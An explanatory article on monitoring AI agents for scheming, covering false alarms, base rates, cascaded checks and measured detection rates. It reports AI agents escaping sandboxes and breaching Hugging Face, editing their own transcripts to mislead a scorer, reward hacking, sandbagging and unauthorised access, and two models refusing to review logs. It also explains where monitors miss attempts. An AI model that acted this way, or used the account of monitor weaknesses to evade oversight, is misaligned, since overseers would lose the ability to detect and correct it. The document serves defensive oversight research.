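# Sequential detection of misbehaving AI agents: false alarms, repeated attempts and the chance of a catch in time

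## The assumption that repeated attempts get an agent caught

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions of its own, such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages. A scheming agent covertly pursues goals its overseers would reject. Because people cannot read everything an agent does, they rely on a monitor, meaning any automated system that scores an agent's actions or reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A high enough score raises an alarm, which people then review. Sequential detection is the statistical problem of deciding, after each action, whether the record so far justifies an alarm. The overseers can make each decision themselves or apply a rule they fixed beforehand.

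Plans for containing AI systems that their developers do not trust often assume that someone will notice repeated attempts. Here, an attempt is one action or task in which the agent tries something forbidden, and a campaign is all of an agent's attempts towards one forbidden end. The assumption is appealing because a monitor that misses most attempts might still catch most campaigns. Whether it catches them before they succeed depends on several conditions that are easy to overlook.

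Monitoring of this kind is already routine. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well overseers can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A detection can trigger automated safeguards or a human review. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a May 2026 report, lists four places to look: the model's internal activations (the traces of its computation), its chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a task), its external actions, and its messages to other agents. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor is typically another advanced AI agent that reviews actions and reasoning text, and it works alongside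 ordinary security and network monitoring.

Developers use such monitors in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, followed by a human response: probes on the model's activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents that AI companies use internally.

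### Scores, thresholds and rates

Suppose a monitor scores each action from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. The table gives invented results for three thresholds, using 10,000 innocent actions and 100 attempts.

| Threshold | Innocent actions flagged, of 10,000 | False-positive rate | Attempts flagged, of 100 | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
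| 50 | 1,000 | 10% | 60 | 60% | 6 |
| 70 | 200 | 2% | 30 | 30% | 15 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that the monitor flags, and the detection rate is the share of attempts that it flags. Both fall as the threshold rises, because every action that scores above 90 also scores above 50, so raising the threshold from 50 to 90 can only remove alarms, both true and false. To improve one rate without worsening the other, overseers need a better monitor.

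In this example, a flag is stronger evidence of misbehavior when the threshold is stricter. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the agent misbehaves divided by its probability if the agent does not. For a flag, this is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which rises from 6 to 100 down the table. At a threshold of 90, the monitor leaves 90% of attempts and 99.9% of innocent actions unflagged. The likelihood ratio for the absence of a flag is therefore about 0.90, which makes it very weak evidence of innocence.

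The base rate is the share of all monitored items that are attempts. In the example it is 100 in 10,100, or about 1%, which is high. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search in which real cases were far rarer. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases like those in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity, or about one incident per 120 million transcripts. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, which is usually innocent, so the 2% is not the false-positive rate of a misbehaviour monitor. But the search shows how much material a second stage may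 have to review to find a handful of real cases.

People cannot review 9.2 million alarms, and even automated review costs money. The alarm budget is the number of false alarms that reviewers can handle in a given time. In practice, this budget often determines the threshold, which then determines the detection rate.

### The formula behind the assumption

Write *d* for the probability that the monitor flags a single attempt and *n* for the number of attempts. One attempt escapes with probability 1 − *d*. If each attempt is a fresh draw, two escape with probability (1 − *d*)², and all *n* escape with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one flag is therefore

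1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

At the strictest threshold in the table, the monitor flags each attempt with probability *d* = 0.1. In a campaign of twenty attempts, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.9²⁰, about 12%, so the chance that it flags at least one is 88%. That chance passes 50% at seven attempts and reaches 99% at 44.

The result is sensitive to *d*. At *d* = 0.01, twenty attempts give only an 18% chance of a flag, and it takes 230 to reach 90%. When the detection rate is ten times lower, it takes roughly ten times as many attempts to reach the same chance of a flag, and the agent may not need to make that many.

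Network defenders had the same idea well before anyone applied it to AI. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argued that an intruder inside a network leaves many indicators, and the defender has to detect only one of them to start a response. This reverses the defender's dilemma often cited in security, in which an intruder has to exploit only one victim while the defender has to protect them all. The probability of discovery rises as the intrusion spreads to other systems: "the bigger the incident, the more likely someone is going to notice." Bejtlich cautioned that detection depends on how much of the network the defender can observe, which security teams often do not control.

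A month later, a second post on the same blog, TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), conceded that detection gets harder as the intruder stays for less time and takes less data. It counted both as good for the defence, since a brief intrusion that takes little data does less damage. That is fair for theft where the harm depends on how much is taken, but less fair where a single success does most of the harm, which is the case that worries people about scheming agents.

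Anthropic (2025) applied a version of this argument to AI in a pilot report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4. If the model tried sabotage as difficult as the report considers, Anthropic expected it to "fail visibly often enough for us to notice a general tendency". In many cases, Anthropic also expected it to fail often enough on one particular route that the company could add safeguards there.

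### What has to be true

Spelled out, the argument that repetition leads to a timely catch has five premises:

1. Success takes several attempts.
2. Each attempt has at least some minimum chance of raising a flag.
3. Those chances are close to independent, so that one miss does not make the next more likely.
4. The overseers can afford the threshold that this minimum chance requires.
5. An alarm stops the agent in time.

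A sixth assumption, usually unstated, is that the agent does not adapt its behavior to the monitor. The following sections examine all six. All six matter, and the record of 2025 and 2026 already gives some reason to doubt most of them.

Anthropic's confidence in 2025 rested on Opus 4 being clumsy. The model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, and it could not reliably hide its reasoning even when testers told it to. Clumsiness increases the number of attempts an agent needs and makes each one easier to spot, so the defender loses both advantages against a more capable agent. Anthropic said the evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that require long, highly reliable execution without detection, but less about harms that could follow from a single action. With *n* = 1, the formula reduces to *d*, so repetition adds nothing to the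 chance of a catch. Anthropic had rated the risk from Opus 4 as very low, though not negligible. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The formula allows for imperfect detection as long as *d* stays above some floor. This matters because every known method of AI oversight lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and others, states. But if *d* is zero, no number of attempts produces a flag. The simplest way for this to happen is that the monitor does not cover the place where the attempt is made. In July 2026, AI agents working through a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments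 meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) stresses in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning was not running at the time. Anthropic also had a coverage gap. Its first search for incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a further set in which Claude also had internet access, and that set contained the fourth incident. monika_j and Hobbhahn sensibly separate three claims: that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a rogue agent where they do run, and that they deserve trust.

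It is easy to assume wrongly that attempts are detected independently of each other. Suppose a monitor always detects one kind of attempt and never detects another, and each campaign uses only one kind. If one campaign in ten uses the detectable kind, the average detection rate across campaigns is 10% per attempt. The chance of catching a campaign of twenty attempts is also 10%, compared with 88% if detections were independent, because the nineteen later attempts always have the same result as the first. An average detection rate from a test set is not enough to determine which of these cases applies.

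The false alarm rate matters because repetition also makes innocent agents more likely to be flagged. At the strictest threshold in the table, where only one innocent action in a thousand raises a flag, an honest agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. If overseers treated a single flag as proof of scheming, they would soon condemn most honest agents that take many actions. They could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but this would also lower *d*, and the estimate that twenty attempts are enough to catch an agent relied on a higher *d*.

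The July breach is somewhat encouraging about timing. OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, says that the monitoring system it had since deployed would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own reconstruction, and the team would still have had to act on the page. A day's warning is enough to prevent some harms but not others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reflects this difference. It argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats, and it describes after-the-fact monitoring separately from interventions that block an action. An irreversible action has to be blocked before it causes harm, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of blocking as a core approach to AI safety.

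Agents may also adapt to monitoring. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 could sabotage rarely enough to slip past spot-checks but often enough to succeed at least once. The model did extremely badly under conditions resembling real deployment with intermittent monitoring, but was somewhat competent when an obvious difference distinguished monitored cases from unmonitored ones. Anthropic was not confident that its testers had drawn out the model's full ability, and it expected models in the near future to be capable of subverting many of its safeguards. In the OpenAI incident, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. Henry reports that roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. All were small, but METR could not rule out better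 ones that it had missed. An agent that edits the record the monitor depends on is not making independent draws at a fixed *d*. The UK institute's testing of models before release also shows that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than Taylor and colleagues had anticipated.

### Where the statistical tools come from

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and colleagues at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group developed sequential analysis, the mathematics of deciding while data arrive, for industrial quality control. An inspector who tests items one at a time and stops once there is enough evidence usually needs fewer tests than one who fixes the sample size beforehand. This work produced Wald's test, which adds up weak evidence from many observations. The United States government restricted access to the method because of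 its military value. At Bletchley Park, Alan Turing independently developed a similar procedure for deciding whether different messages enciphered on the German Enigma machine belonged together.

Network security researchers have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, when they began building intrusion detection systems. The early systems looked for attacks on a single computer. Later ones watched network traffic, and some combined evidence from several sources to find attacks that unfold in stages, which is similar to detecting a campaign.

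Researchers have begun to test sequential detectors on AI agents. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a test that replayed recorded streams of agent tasks. A detector withdrew an agent's permission to continue once the accumulated evidence crossed a limit. None of the 48 unattacked streams set off a false alarm. The better of two detectors stopped 31 of the 48 attacked streams, after 2.68 tasks on average. The other 17 reached the end of their four-task recordings without an alarm.

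## Rare misbehaviour and the false-alarm budget

In the replay test of agent tasks described above, the detector raised no false alarms on 48 unattacked streams. A detector that flags 6% of innocent streams would still raise none in a test of this size about one time in twenty. If a company's agents ran 10 million tasks a month, that detector would raise about 600,000 false alarms. Whether overseers can use a monitor depends on how rare misbehaviour is and on error rates too small for a 48-stream test to measure.

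### The share of alarms that are real

Suppose a monitor checks *N* items, of which a share *p* are attempts. It flags attempts at the detection rate *d* and innocent items at the false-positive rate *f*. On average it raises *Npd* real alarms and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given an attempt into the probability of an attempt given an alarm. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. The base-rate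 fallacy is the mistake of relying on the 99% figure while ignoring how rare the disease is.

The likelihood ratio, *d*/*f*, gives the same answer faster. The odds of misbehaviour after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Here the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and the ratio is 99, so they end at about 1 to 101.

### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Each day it produces about a million audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate of intrusion records is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

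If the installation's detector flags every intrusive record and only one innocent record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it detects 70% of intrusive records at the same false-alarm rate, the share falls only to 58%. If it detects all of them but flags one innocent record in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%.

When false alarms far outnumber real ones, the share of alarms that are real is roughly *pd*/*f*. A detector that catches half of all intrusions can at most double this share by catching the rest, because *d* cannot exceed 1. Cutting *f* to a hundredth of its value can raise the share almost a hundredfold. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms. The detection rate still determines how many intrusions it catches.

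An alarm budget depends on how many alarms people can check and on how many false ones they will tolerate before they stop checking properly. In Axelsson's example, the day's log contains 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day. A security officer might manage to check that many, but at most two of the 102 alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms by then. He had no experiments from computer security on how many false alarms people tolerate. He drew on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most would lose faith in a device long before half of its alarms were false.

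He then compared his requirement with published test results. Several systems had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so only between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine, all missed the target by at least a factor of ten. Some signature detectors, which look for known attack patterns, came close to it, but their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them.

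Axelsson called his input probabilities subjective, and a reader may dispute them, but his conclusion holds even if they change by a fairly large amount. If intrusions were ten times as common, the acceptable false-positive rate would be ten times higher, which is still only 1 in 10,000.

### The same arithmetic for AI agents

Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million trajectories a month, each the full record of one task, and its reviewers can read 1,000 of them. Even if no agent misbehaves, the monitor can wrongly flag at most one trajectory in 10,000 without exceeding that limit. These numbers are invented but realistic in scale. IT Brief UK reported in 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months, with about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts.

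Suppose also that ten of the 10 million trajectories contain an attempt. The table holds the detection rate at 60% to isolate the effect of the false-positive rate. The last column assumes that reviewers pick 1,000 alarms at random when there are more than they can read.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a month | Real alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real | Real cases that reviewers reach |
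|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 6 | 0.001% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 6 | 0.006% | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% | 0.6 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 6 | 6% | 6 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, six of 1,006 alarms are real. At 5%, there are 500,000 alarms. The monitor still flags 60% of attempts, but reviewers who sample the alarms at random reach a real case only about once every seven years.

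Reviewers would start with the highest-scoring alarms rather than choose at random, and this amounts to raising the threshold. A higher threshold weakens the argument that repeated attempts will get an agent caught. If the threshold needed to stay within the alarm budget cuts the detection rate from 60% to 10% per attempt, it takes 22 attempts instead of 3 for the chance of at least one flag to reach 90%.

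The number of alarms a team can review grows only in proportion to the number of reviewers. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses a figure of 12 alerts per analyst per hour, or five minutes each. At that rate, 500,000 alarms would occupy about 260 people full time, and a long agent trajectory probably takes more than five minutes to judge.

Growth in activity makes the problem harder. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions, which would lower the base rate. With AI agents, attempts might rise in proportion to use, since the same model does much of the work. The base rate would then stay the same, but ten times as many trajectories would still require a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate unless the company hired more reviewers.

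### What counts as one item

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what unit the detector judges. In Axelsson's installation, a rate of 1 in 100,000 gives ten false alarms a day if the detector judges single records, but one a day if it judges events of ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000 in both cases, so the share of alarms that are real stays the same, but the workload differs by a factor of ten.

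For agents the difference can be much larger, because false alarms on single actions compound over a session. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per action, an innocent session of 1,000 actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Across ten million such sessions, about 950,000 would be flagged. To keep that number within 1,000, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10 million per action.

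That figure assumes that false alarms within a session are independent, but often they will not be. One harmless behaviour may set off the same alarm fifty times in one session and never in the next. The average number of alarms stays the same, but they fall in fewer sessions, and a reviewer can clear fifty identical alarms together.

Erbacher gives a more drastic example, in which a detector judges network traffic one packet at a time. A packet is the small unit in which networks send data. The detector wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, and the network receives 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day, a volume from 2011. This would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour and require nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher grants that judging whole sessions is less of a problem, but the calculation shows that when the unit is small, a false-alarm rate below 1% can still produce more alarms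 than any organisation would hire analysts to review.

Overseers have another reason to judge larger units. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that each step of a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. After incidents with a long-running model, the company added a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. The user can then check the trajectory and resume if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to reduce needless interruptions.

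Judging each trajectory only once prevents false alarms from accumulating over repeated checks, but the verdict comes after the agent has finished. A monitor that checks after every action can intervene earlier, but each check can raise a false alarm, so overseers have to spread their false-alarm budget across the checks.

### What security operations centres found

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's network and handles its alarms. These teams have dealt with rare attacks and frequent alarms for decades, but they seldom publish their data. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained four years of records from the centre that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. The network monitor there raised 115 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day.

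The researchers could sort 14.4 million alerts from the last twenty months by cause. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of them, failed attempts for 27%, and legitimate activity that matched a detection rule for 49%. They could not explain the remaining 24%. An automatic system blocked or handled 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour per person, nine people could check fewer than 900 in an eight-hour day.

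Even the 0.01% overstates how visible real attacks were. Three attacks produced those 1,114 alerts, and 1,101 came from one intruder who scanned other machines noisily after breaking in. In another of the three, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency and set off a single alert on a day with 24,921. The centre still found that attack through its network monitor, so detection is not hopeless when few alarms are real. Yang and colleagues suggest that unusual patterns of alerts can help analysts pick out true attacks. But the centre also missed attacks despite its enormous number of false alarms. Users or other outside parties, not the network alerts, revealed four of the eleven successful attacks in the four years.

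The data came from one centre on an unusually open research network and left out alerts from other tools. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a similar workload elsewhere, based on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 in seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, who added that "we still have to look at them". Other answers varied widely. One survey participant judged one alert in 100 to be an actual threat, and another judged 50 in 200 to be.

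The 99% is the share of alarms that are false, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that are flagged. In the AI example above, 99.4% of alarms are false even though the monitor flags only 0.01% of innocent trajectories. Researchers also confuse the two. Erbacher found papers that used "false alarm rate" for either quantity, and some that used it for the share of attacks missed.

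After a long run of false alarms, people tire and begin to distrust the next one. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, in which attackers installed malware to steal customers' card data. A newly bought detection tool raised an alarm, which the company's security centre in Bangalore passed on to Minneapolis, but staff there took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. The researchers describe this as common, because teams that distrust their alarms do not want software to interrupt the business in response to one. False alarms can therefore also undermine the last premise of the repetition argument, that an alarm stops the intruder in time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* looks for rules about how long to wait before responding, as a middle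 course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

### Harmless true triggers

Some practitioners object that complaints about false alarms unfairly blame the tools. Alahmadi and colleagues studied the question partly because an earlier interview study had found that analysts did not regard false positives as a serious problem. Their own interviews suggest that this is because most of what analysts loosely call false positives are "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly found what it was designed to find, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule may flag every computer with an outdated version of Java at a company that has knowingly kept its old machines.

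The Illinois data support this. Of the roughly 7 million benign triggers, 2.7 million came from outside firms that the centre had hired to test its defences. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented. Testing also triggers alerts at AI companies, and many of OpenAI's 1,000 alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the system.

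The objection is right about the quality of the tools. A better scan detector will still flag an authorised scan, so reviewers need a record of who authorised what. But until someone has checked it, a benign trigger uses up as much of the alarm budget as any other false alarm. Yang and colleagues needed two of the centre's analysts and a good deal of manual work to identify the benign triggers in their data. Some researchers assume that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but Erbacher points out that nobody has validated this.

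Overseers can put known harmless sources on a list of exceptions. This is effective and takes little effort, but any attempt from a listed source will then go undetected.

### Why anomaly detection rarely left the laboratory

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but network operators used hardly any of them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson proposed several reasons in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning works best at recognising things similar to its training examples, whereas an anomaly detector has to find things it has never encountered. Errors also do far more harm than in product recommendation, where a bad suggestion matters little. Normal network traffic varies so much that unusual activity is common and mostly harmless, and an alarm that reports only that something is unusual leaves the analyst to work out what it means. Researchers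 also lacked realistic public data for testing their systems.

Some of this applies less to today's AI monitors, since a language model can generate an explanation when it flags an action. But the consequences of errors and the variety of innocent behaviour are still problems.

Later experience fits the diagnosis. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) note that alerts still typically come from rules and signatures, though experts had forecast the end of rule-based detection as early as 2010. Only two of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used tools based on machine learning. According to Erbacher, most research systems still wrongly flagged around 1 item in 100, and the best about 1 in 1,000. Axelsson had asked for 1 in 100,000.

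*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate programs. The detector averaged 99.4% accuracy in the laboratory, and in one trial it flagged all 83 malicious commands, while Windows Defender, the standard antivirus program, flagged eight. When Stamp ran it on a live stream of commands from many client machines, it produced far more false positives than expected. Stamp attributes this to the base rate and advises against letting such a detector raise alarms without at least some filtering.

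Accuracy was a poor way to foresee this problem because it counts every innocent item correctly left alone as a success. In Axelsson's installation, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.998% accurate. Stamp had also added synthetic malicious examples to balance the training data, which is a reasonable way to train a classifier but makes the data a poor guide to the mix of innocent and malicious items in actual use.

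Test conditions can mislead in other ways. *Automated False Positive Filtering for esNetwork Alerts* (Zhu, 2022) describes a filter meant to reduce one security company's false alarms. The filter was 97% accurate in validation, 88% on recent data and 58% on events that analysts had reviewed. Zhu blames the decline on a shortage of clearly labelled data, and this was an internship project, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact figures.

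Hand-written rules involve the same trade-off. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) finds that using rules that match a general characteristic of attacks, to try to catch more attacks, significantly increases analysts' workload. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data.

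### Cascades of cheap and costly checks

Few monitors can reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 on their own and still detect much misbehaviour. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a cheap check runs on every trajectory and a more expensive one runs on those the first check flags. If each check wrongly flags 1% of the innocent trajectories it is run on, the first flags 100,000 out of 10 million and the second flags 1,000 of those. If the second check costs 100 times as much per trajectory as the first, the cascade costs a fiftieth as much as running the second check on everything.

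The cascade's false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the two stages' errors are independent. In general, it is the first stage's rate multiplied by the second stage's rate *among innocent trajectories that the first stage has already flagged*. That second rate may be much higher than 1%. If the second stage flags 1% of all innocent trajectories but 20% of those that the first stage flagged, it passes on 20,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. In the worst case, both stages flag exactly the same innocent trajectories, and the second stage removes no false alarms.

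The two stages' false positives are likely to be somewhat dependent, because the innocent trajectories that reach the second stage already look like misbehaviour. An authorised security test looks like an attack to a small classifier and may well look like one to a larger model too. The second stage helps most when it has information that the first lacked, such as the agent's instructions. Developers should measure the second stage's false-positive rate on the items that the first stage passes on, because a random sample of innocent trajectories would understate it.

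Each stage also misses some attempts, and later stages can't recover an attempt that the first one missed. If two stages each detect 80% of attempts and their misses are independent, the cascade detects 64%. Overlap helps here, because the cascade detects the full 80% when both stages detect the same attempts. Ideally, the two stages would flag the same attempts but different innocent behaviour, which is hard to arrange with two similar models.

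Cascades can work well in practice. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested a second stage that combined weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It identified all 592 attacks in the data with two false positives. Because such a stage works from alerts, its score cannot reveal attacks that set off none.

A person usually does the last check, and people also make errors. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. They correctly judged whether an alarm pointed to a true security problem in 83% of cases, but could rarely give a correct justification. The study was small, and the 83% figure does not separate accuracy on real alarms from accuracy on false ones. If reviewers were right 83% of the time on both, they would confirm five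 of the six real cases in the AI example and wrongly confirm 170 of the 1,000 false ones, leaving 175 trajectories to investigate in depth.

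## What current AI monitors catch at a fixed false-positive rate

The detection rates in the examples so far were invented. Since 2025, several groups have measured real ones, usually by fixing a false-positive rate and counting how many known cases of misbehaviour the monitor flags. The false-positive rate has to be fixed because any monitor can detect every attempt by flagging everything. The best monitors do well at a false-positive rate of 5%, but that is 500 times the rate that the company in the previous section's example could tolerate.

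### Reward hacking and sandbagging

Much of the public evidence comes from MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR (2025) assembled it because it had begun using AI monitors in its own evaluations and had no labelled cases to test them on. METR focused on reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a task in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by ignoring an explicit rule against a shortcut. Sandbagging means underperforming on purpose, by sabotaging the work, refusing it on a pretext or giving up early.

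The agents in the 103 reward-hacking runs cheated without being told to. METR found these runs through anomalous scores, keyword searches and automated classification, and people then reviewed each one. Most of the sandbagging was staged. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag without getting caught. A second model then edited the agent's written reasoning to hide the instruction, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

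METR's monitors were ordinary language models with a simple prompt. Each read a transcript in chunks and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10, with a reason. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its researchers could review about that many false alarms when evaluating a new model.

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran the test with two of METR's original monitor models and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitor caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the logs. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but the researchers stayed close to METR's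 wording to keep the comparison fair.

Newer models therefore helped a good deal with reward hacking but hardly at all with sandbagging. METR's earlier results suggest why. When METR hid the agent's reasoning from the monitor, detection of sandbagging got worse but detection of reward hacking barely changed, although the reward hacking comparison had few runs. Reward hacking is usually visible in the agent's code, whereas an agent that fails on purpose can produce the same output as a weaker agent that is trying to succeed. METR thinks that some sandbagging cannot be detected from a single transcript and that overseers may need to compare an agent's performance across tasks.

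Some of the misses were obvious cases. In one run, METR asked an agent to make a program faster, but the agent instead slowed the clock that the scoring script used. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR's monitors also failed to flag a few obvious cases in its evaluation of GPT-5, which METR found by other means.

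The staged cases probably make the monitors look better than they are. METR describes many of the cases as obvious, and it made little effort to get the agents to hide their behaviour well. But it also put little work into the monitors, and used one prompt for all of them.

### Scheming on secret instructions

Reward hacking is often quite open. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on behavior closer to scheming, which they define as actively deceiving humans about actions and intentions while pursuing misaligned goals. Leading models rarely do this unprompted, so the researchers gave agents an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, such as scheduling a meeting by email while also forwarding sensitive messages to an outsider. They removed the secret instruction from the transcript before a monitor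 read it. They also removed the agent's reasoning, assuming that future overseers may be unable to read it or rely on it.

The monitors were chosen and tuned on 2,000 synthetic trajectories, half of them scheming. A model wrote 1,000 of these as whole transcripts and then revised them to look more realistic. For the other 1,000, one model played the agent while another simulated its surroundings. The test set was more realistic, with 7,500 trajectories, again half of them scheming, from five environments in which agents ran real code. A program checked whether the agent had completed the secret task.

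Storf and colleagues wanted monitors that work at low false-positive rates, so they measured the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate only between 0 and 20%. They scaled it so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1. The best monitors from a simple search over three models and fifteen prompts scored 0.853 and 0.866, depending on which synthetic data the researchers used to choose them.

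This score equals the average detection rate over that range, so the better monitor detected about 87% of scheming trajectories on average as its false-positive rate went from 0 to 20%. The average is a poor guide to the detection rate at any one false-positive rate. A score of 0.866 guarantees a detection rate of only 46% at a 5% false-positive rate, though the true figure is probably well above that. A monitor that detected nothing at false-positive rates below 1 in 10,000 would lose at most 0.0005 from its score, because those rates make up only one two-thousandth of the range.

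More elaborate tuning, through automated prompt optimisation or repeated human editing, generally gave no further gain. It sometimes made the monitors worse on the test set because they had adapted to quirks of the synthetic data. The synthetic data was not the only problem, since a monitor that Storf and colleagues tuned on 1,000 trajectories from the realistic environments scored 0.81. They suspect a broader limit on what a monitor can infer from actions alone. Monitors often caught misbehaviour because the code was needlessly complicated or because what the agent told the user did not match what it did. They commonly missed harmful actions that had a plausible technical justification.

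Storf and colleagues excluded about 49% of the trajectories with a secret task because the agent had not completed it, so their detection rates apply only to successful attempts. To catch a campaign of repeated attempts before it succeeds, a monitor has to flag the failed ones. These could be easier to detect, if the agent was clumsy, or harder, if it gave up before doing anything conspicuous. METR labelled attempts whether or not they succeeded, which makes its data more relevant to repeated attempts, though it found that attempts can be ambiguous.

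### Reading activations instead of text

The monitors described above all read text. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and it takes far less compute to run than a second language model. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for interpreting AI models, describes such probes in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Its researchers compared average activations across simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To check what the direction represented, they looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One such passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test.

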